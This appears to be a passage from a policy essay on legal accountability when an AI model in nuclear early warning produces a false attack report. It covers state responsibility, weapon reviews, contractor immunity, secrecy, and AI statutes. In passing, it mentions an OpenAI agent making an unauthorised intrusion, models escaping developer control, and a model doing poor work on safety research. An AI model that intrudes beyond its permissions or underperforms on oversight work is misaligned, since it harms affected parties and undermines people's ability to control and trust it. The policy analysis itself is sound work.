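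In a crisis that lasts for days, a notice sent within hours could stop leaders from blaming the wrong country, but it would come too late for a leader with only minutes to decide. For such cases, a state needs to set a rule in advance that a cyber intrusion never counts as confirmation of a nuclear attack, even if it reaches the state's warning network. This rule would also cover intrusions that no company reports. OpenAI expects open-weight models to soon match the abilities of the models in its July test, and an agent that a third party runs on such a model may have no developer monitoring it.

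## Who is legally answerable for a failure

Hotlines, independent sensors and prompt notices from developers can all fail. Suppose an American warning system uses an AI model that a contractor adapted from a commercial developer's product. The model merges radar and infrared data, misreads both, and falsely reports a missile attack. An officer passes the report on as confirmed. The president orders a nuclear strike on a foreign missile base, and the strike kills thousands of people in a nearby town. The other country learns of the error in time and does not retaliate, so courts still exist to decide who is responsible.

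Responsibility for the strike can be causal, legal or political. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone who could have prevented the strike by acting differently, including the developer, the contractor, the officials who approved the system, the officer and the president. Legal responsibility belongs to anyone a court can punish or order to pay. Political responsibility belongs to those who must explain themselves to voters, legislators and other governments, and who may lose office. The president would bear most of the political responsibility. Legal responsibility is harder to assign, because it depends on who brings the case and in which court.

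### The state that fired

Responsibility between states is fairly clear. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own, whatever the organ's position. The officer and the president are both organs of the United States, so the strike is an American act. As with radar, it makes no difference who built the software. If Britain launched a strike because of an American model's error, Britain would be responsible. The United States would share responsibility only if it had knowingly helped Britain act unlawfully.

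The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted the articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them. But international courts regularly apply their main rules as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

The harder question is whether the strike breached an obligation. The UN Charter forbids the use of force but allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The United States would say that it honestly believed an attack was under way. In its 2003 judgment on American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had actually attacked it. On that approach, an honest belief is not enough. Some lawyers would still excuse a reasonable mistake, and evidence of how the government had tested its AI would then be central.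 A government that had ignored a fail-safe review would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan accept its jurisdiction in general, and each excludes disputes of roughly this kind. Britain, for example, excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented.

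In the nearest real case, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in July 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice the following year under a treaty on civil aviation. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. State responsibility can therefore lead to compensation without a court ruling, but in this case it took about eight years.

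### The duty to review new weapons

A state might also have broken the law before the strike by failing to review the system. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. But *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) says the prevailing view is that this duty is not customary law, so it binds only the parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Britain and France have joined, but declared that the rules it introduced do not apply to nuclear weapons.

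The AI in the invented case may not need a review even where the duty applies, because it only informs a decision. Reinhold and colleagues expect a review to cover AI that finds and attacks targets by itself, including its software and sensors. They report that lawyers disagree about decision support. Some would include it if it is integral to military decisions and makes humanitarian law harder to apply. Others would include it only if a state has chosen to extend its reviews that far. The American-led 2023 declaration on military AI takes the broader approach by calling for legal reviews of military AI capabilities in general, but it is not binding.

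The broader view makes more sense for nuclear warning, where software that doesn't control a weapon can do as much harm as software that fires one. But even a thorough legal review might not have prevented the strike. Reviewers ask whether a system can be used lawfully, and detecting missiles is lawful. They would also have to ask how often the software is wrong and what happens when it is, which are questions for a fail-safe review.

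Models that keep learning in service are also difficult to review, because they soon differ from the version that was reviewed. One proposal is to repeat the review periodically after deployment. Reinhold and colleagues write that states should arguably ban such learning altogether in weapons that attack without further human input. A state could reasonably apply the same ban to nuclear warning, where crews need to know that the model they are using is the one that was tested and passed.

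### Commanders and the accountability gap

Criminal law mostly punishes people who intended harm or knew they would cause it. The officer in the invented case believed the report, and the president believed the officer. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The doctrine doesn't fit this case well, because an AI model cannot commit a crime and an honest mistake by the officer would not usually be one.

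Some charges would still be possible. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a court martial could convict an officer who skipped a required check with the radar crews. A leader who deliberately aimed at the town would commit a war crime even if the warning had been true. But the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, which might well include commanding the armed forces. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that belong to the International Criminal Court, but the court can also try crimes committed on a member's territory. Whether it could try the president might therefore depend on which country the missile hit.

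Critics of military AI call this an accountability gap. They argue that it is fair to punish people only for what they could foresee and control. The developer could not foresee this particular error, the officer could not see how the model produced its output, and the president had minutes to decide. Punishing the model would be meaningless, so nobody seems to deserve punishment for the thousands of deaths.

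The best reply is to look at earlier decisions. Someone chose to merge the two sensor feeds in one model, someone accepted the test results, and someone decided that officers did not need to see the original readings. These people had months to think, and the risk they took was foreseeable even if the particular error was not. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments have accepted the principle behind this reply, on the grounds that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

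The agreement concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to require that a weapon identify, select and engage targets. A warning model would fall outside that definition because it only identifies targets.

The reply also works better for blame than for punishment, because poor procurement is rarely a crime and dozens of people may each have made one small, defensible choice. The gap in criminal law is therefore real, but it is partial and predates AI. After the *Vincennes* disaster, investigators found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy disciplined nobody, even though people had made the mistake without AI.

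A government could narrow the gap in accountability by requiring a named official to certify each AI system before it enters nuclear service, and to state in writing which tests it passed and which weaknesses remain. The official would be answerable for the certificate, including any omissions, but would not be guilty of every later error. This would prevent responsibility for the decision from being spread across a committee.

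### Suing the supplier

The victims' families might sue the companies instead. American law gives military suppliers a defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

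The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design involves weighing safety against combat effectiveness, which is the government's job. If juries could penalise suppliers for following the government's choice, suppliers would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The duty to warn exists because a supplier with automatic protection would have a reason to hide known dangers for fear of losing the contract.

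AI developers may find this defence harder to use than helicopter makers do. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The supplier has no defence because the government has not really chosen the design of the hatch. A military that buys a general-purpose AI model is doing much the same. In another example, the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction. Similarly, a contract that requires an AI system to process data in five seconds and give a confidence score does not specify how the system reaches its conclusions.

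A developer could strengthen its legal position by having the government approve the system in more detail, including the training data, the alarm threshold and an acceptable error rate. If officials knowingly accepted one false alarm in 10,000 events, the developer could argue that a false alarm within that rate was part of what they had ordered. This would also help safety, because officials would have to decide how much risk to accept.

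The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer that never tested its model on conflicting radar readings would have nothing to report. Procurement officials can deal with this by specifying the tests in the contract.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026) limited military contractors' protection from lawsuits. A Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb there and killed five people with it. Winston Hencely, a soldier whose skull was fractured when he confronted the bomber, sued the contractor for failing to supervise the man. The court let the case proceed, by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the alleged negligence. A contractor is protected when it does what the government directed, but not merely because it works for the military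 in a war zone.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that claimants can now advance a case by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted. But Robert Wagman, one of the firm's lawyers, thinks the ruling "does not change anything", since contractors can still claim immunity in some cases. The ruling could matter for AI. If a contract required two independent assessments and the contractor ran both on the same model, it would have departed from its instructions, and the families could use that against it.

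### Those at whom the weapon was fired

Boyle and Hencely were American servicemen, but the victims in the invented case are foreigners in the place the United States attacked. In the Ninth Circuit case *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s computerised air defence system. They claimed that defects in the design of Aegis had contributed to the mistake.

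The federal appeals court was willing to consider the case but rejected both claims. The law that lets people sue the US government makes an exception for combat in time of war, and the court held that this applied even without a declaration of war and even if the Navy had been negligent. It also ruled that neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people the military directs force against. On this reasoning, a developer that sold a badly flawed warning model could escape liability for the resulting deaths.

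This protection may not cover a developer if a false alarm happens in peacetime, because the court defined a time of war as an organised series of significant hostile encounters. The government would probably still be immune, because the same law excludes claims that arise in foreign countries. The developer would have no such immunity of its own, so it might be more exposed to liability after a false alarm in peacetime than in wartime.

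The *Koohi* ruling may also be weaker since *Hencely*, in which the majority doubted that combat can displace state law unless the conduct at issue was really the military's own. A hidden flaw in the software would not be the Navy's decision, even though firing the missile was. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore broader protection by statute, or narrow it further. The families might also sue in their own country, where judges need not apply an American defence and a developer with worldwide customers may have assets.

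### Indemnities and state secrets

A company that lost in court might still not have to pay, because the US government can agree to cover a contractor's losses from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". A federal procurement rule, *50.104-4 Contract clause*, requires the contracting officer to include this indemnity whenever the approving official decides that the contractor should have it. The indemnity covers claims by outsiders for death, injury and property damage, to the extent that insurance does not. *United States Code · Title 10* allows similar cover for military research contracts.

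Indemnities help victims, because a small software firm could not pay compensation for thousands of deaths. They also help the government find suppliers. But a company with full cover has less financial reason to be careful. Since the contract defines the covered risk, officials could exclude losses from any defect that the company knew about and concealed.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than any of these legal defences. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. Relatives sued General Dynamics and other companies over Phalanx, the ship's last defence against missiles. They filed 2,500 pages of evidence that they said was already public, including statements by the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees.

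In *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), the Fifth Circuit accepted that this evidence might show problems, or even wrongdoing, in how the company made and tested Phalanx, but it still dismissed the case. To prove a defect, the relatives had to show what Phalanx should have done in the exact conditions of the attack, and that information was secret. The court added that even a trial based on public evidence would be too risky, because witnesses might reveal secrets under cross-examination. The Los Angeles Times (1993) pointed out that the government usually invokes this privilege to block suits against itself, but here the privilege ended a dispute between private parties.

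The families in the invented case would be in a worse position. They would have to show how a nuclear warning model should have interpreted particular sensor readings, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The developer's warnings to the Pentagon would also be classified, so a careful company might be unable to prove it had met the third condition in *Boyle*. Most courts that have considered this problem dismiss the case when secrecy deprives the defendant of a valid defence. Developers would then have little legal reason to be careful, because courts would treat careful and careless ones alike.

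Iraq paid the *Stark* families more than $27 million. In both naval disasters, the money came from a state, not the manufacturer.

### The comparison with nuclear power

Civil nuclear law deliberately produces a similar result. The operator of a power station needs a licence, and under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. The state must maintain a regulator with the power to inspect the plant and suspend its licence. After an accident, the main liability treaties make the operator pay whether or not it was at fault, and bar victims from suing anyone else, including the supplier of a faulty part, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. The operator must hold insurance or other funds up to a set amount.

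After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese operator Tepco had to compensate the victims, while General Electric, which had designed the reactors, did not. Holding only the operator liable helps victims, who know whom to sue and need not find out which component failed. It also protects suppliers from being bankrupted by a single faulty part, but it lets negligent suppliers escape liability. India tried to prevent this with a 2010 law that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor builders largely stayed away.

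Channelling would suit nuclear weapons in some respects. The state controls the whole system, so it is the natural defendant. Liability without fault would especially help the families, who would have to prove only that the strike happened and caused their loss, and would not need secret evidence about the software. A US statute does something similar for atomic weapons tests, protecting the contractors and directing claims to the government. Congress could extend this scheme to AI in nuclear command and open it to foreign victims.

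Civil nuclear regulation is harder to apply to nuclear weapons. A civil regulator can close a power station that belongs to someone else, but the state itself operates nuclear command and would have to regulate itself. The closest equivalent is a fail-safe review, whose reviewers can only recommend changes. Insurance would not work either, because the civil treaties exclude accidents caused by armed conflict and no insurer could cover a nuclear war.

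Copying the protection for suppliers is therefore risky. In the civil system, checks by operators and regulators help keep suppliers careful even though they are shielded from liability. If a government channelled liability to itself without setting up comparable checks, developers would lose one of the few legal pressures they still face. It would be better for victims to claim from the state, and for the state to recover money from any company that hid a known defect or falsified a test. Officials could pursue such a claim in a closed court with security-cleared lawyers, which foreign families cannot do.

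### What AI laws reach

Newer laws regulate AI developers directly, but they mostly exclude military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Reinhold and colleagues think it could still matter for technology with both civilian and military uses. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to document and test it under the Act. A military customer could ask for the same documents, but they would not cover a version that a contractor had retrained.

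California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law covers catastrophic risks such as a model giving expert help with making a nuclear weapon or escaping its developer's control. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A false warning inside American nuclear command would probably fall under that exclusion, even if it led to far more than the 50 deaths the definition requires.

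New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so the law will depend more on publicity than on fines. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own safety framework in its civilian business, but they could not examine its classified work without security clearances.

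The deadlines would also help less than they appear to. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's intrusion in Australia, then 30 days to report it. A 72-hour rule would not have shortened the first delay. It could have cut the second to three days if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, which is doubtful because nobody was hurt. The reports also go to American state officials, who have no hotline to a foreign military.

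A narrower duty would be more useful for nuclear systems. Lawmakers could require a developer that knows its model is in nuclear use to report any serious fault in the civilian version to the operator within hours. Millions of people use the civilian versions, so many faults will appear there first, as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research did. The developer would not need access to classified data, and the operator could then test its own version for the same fault.
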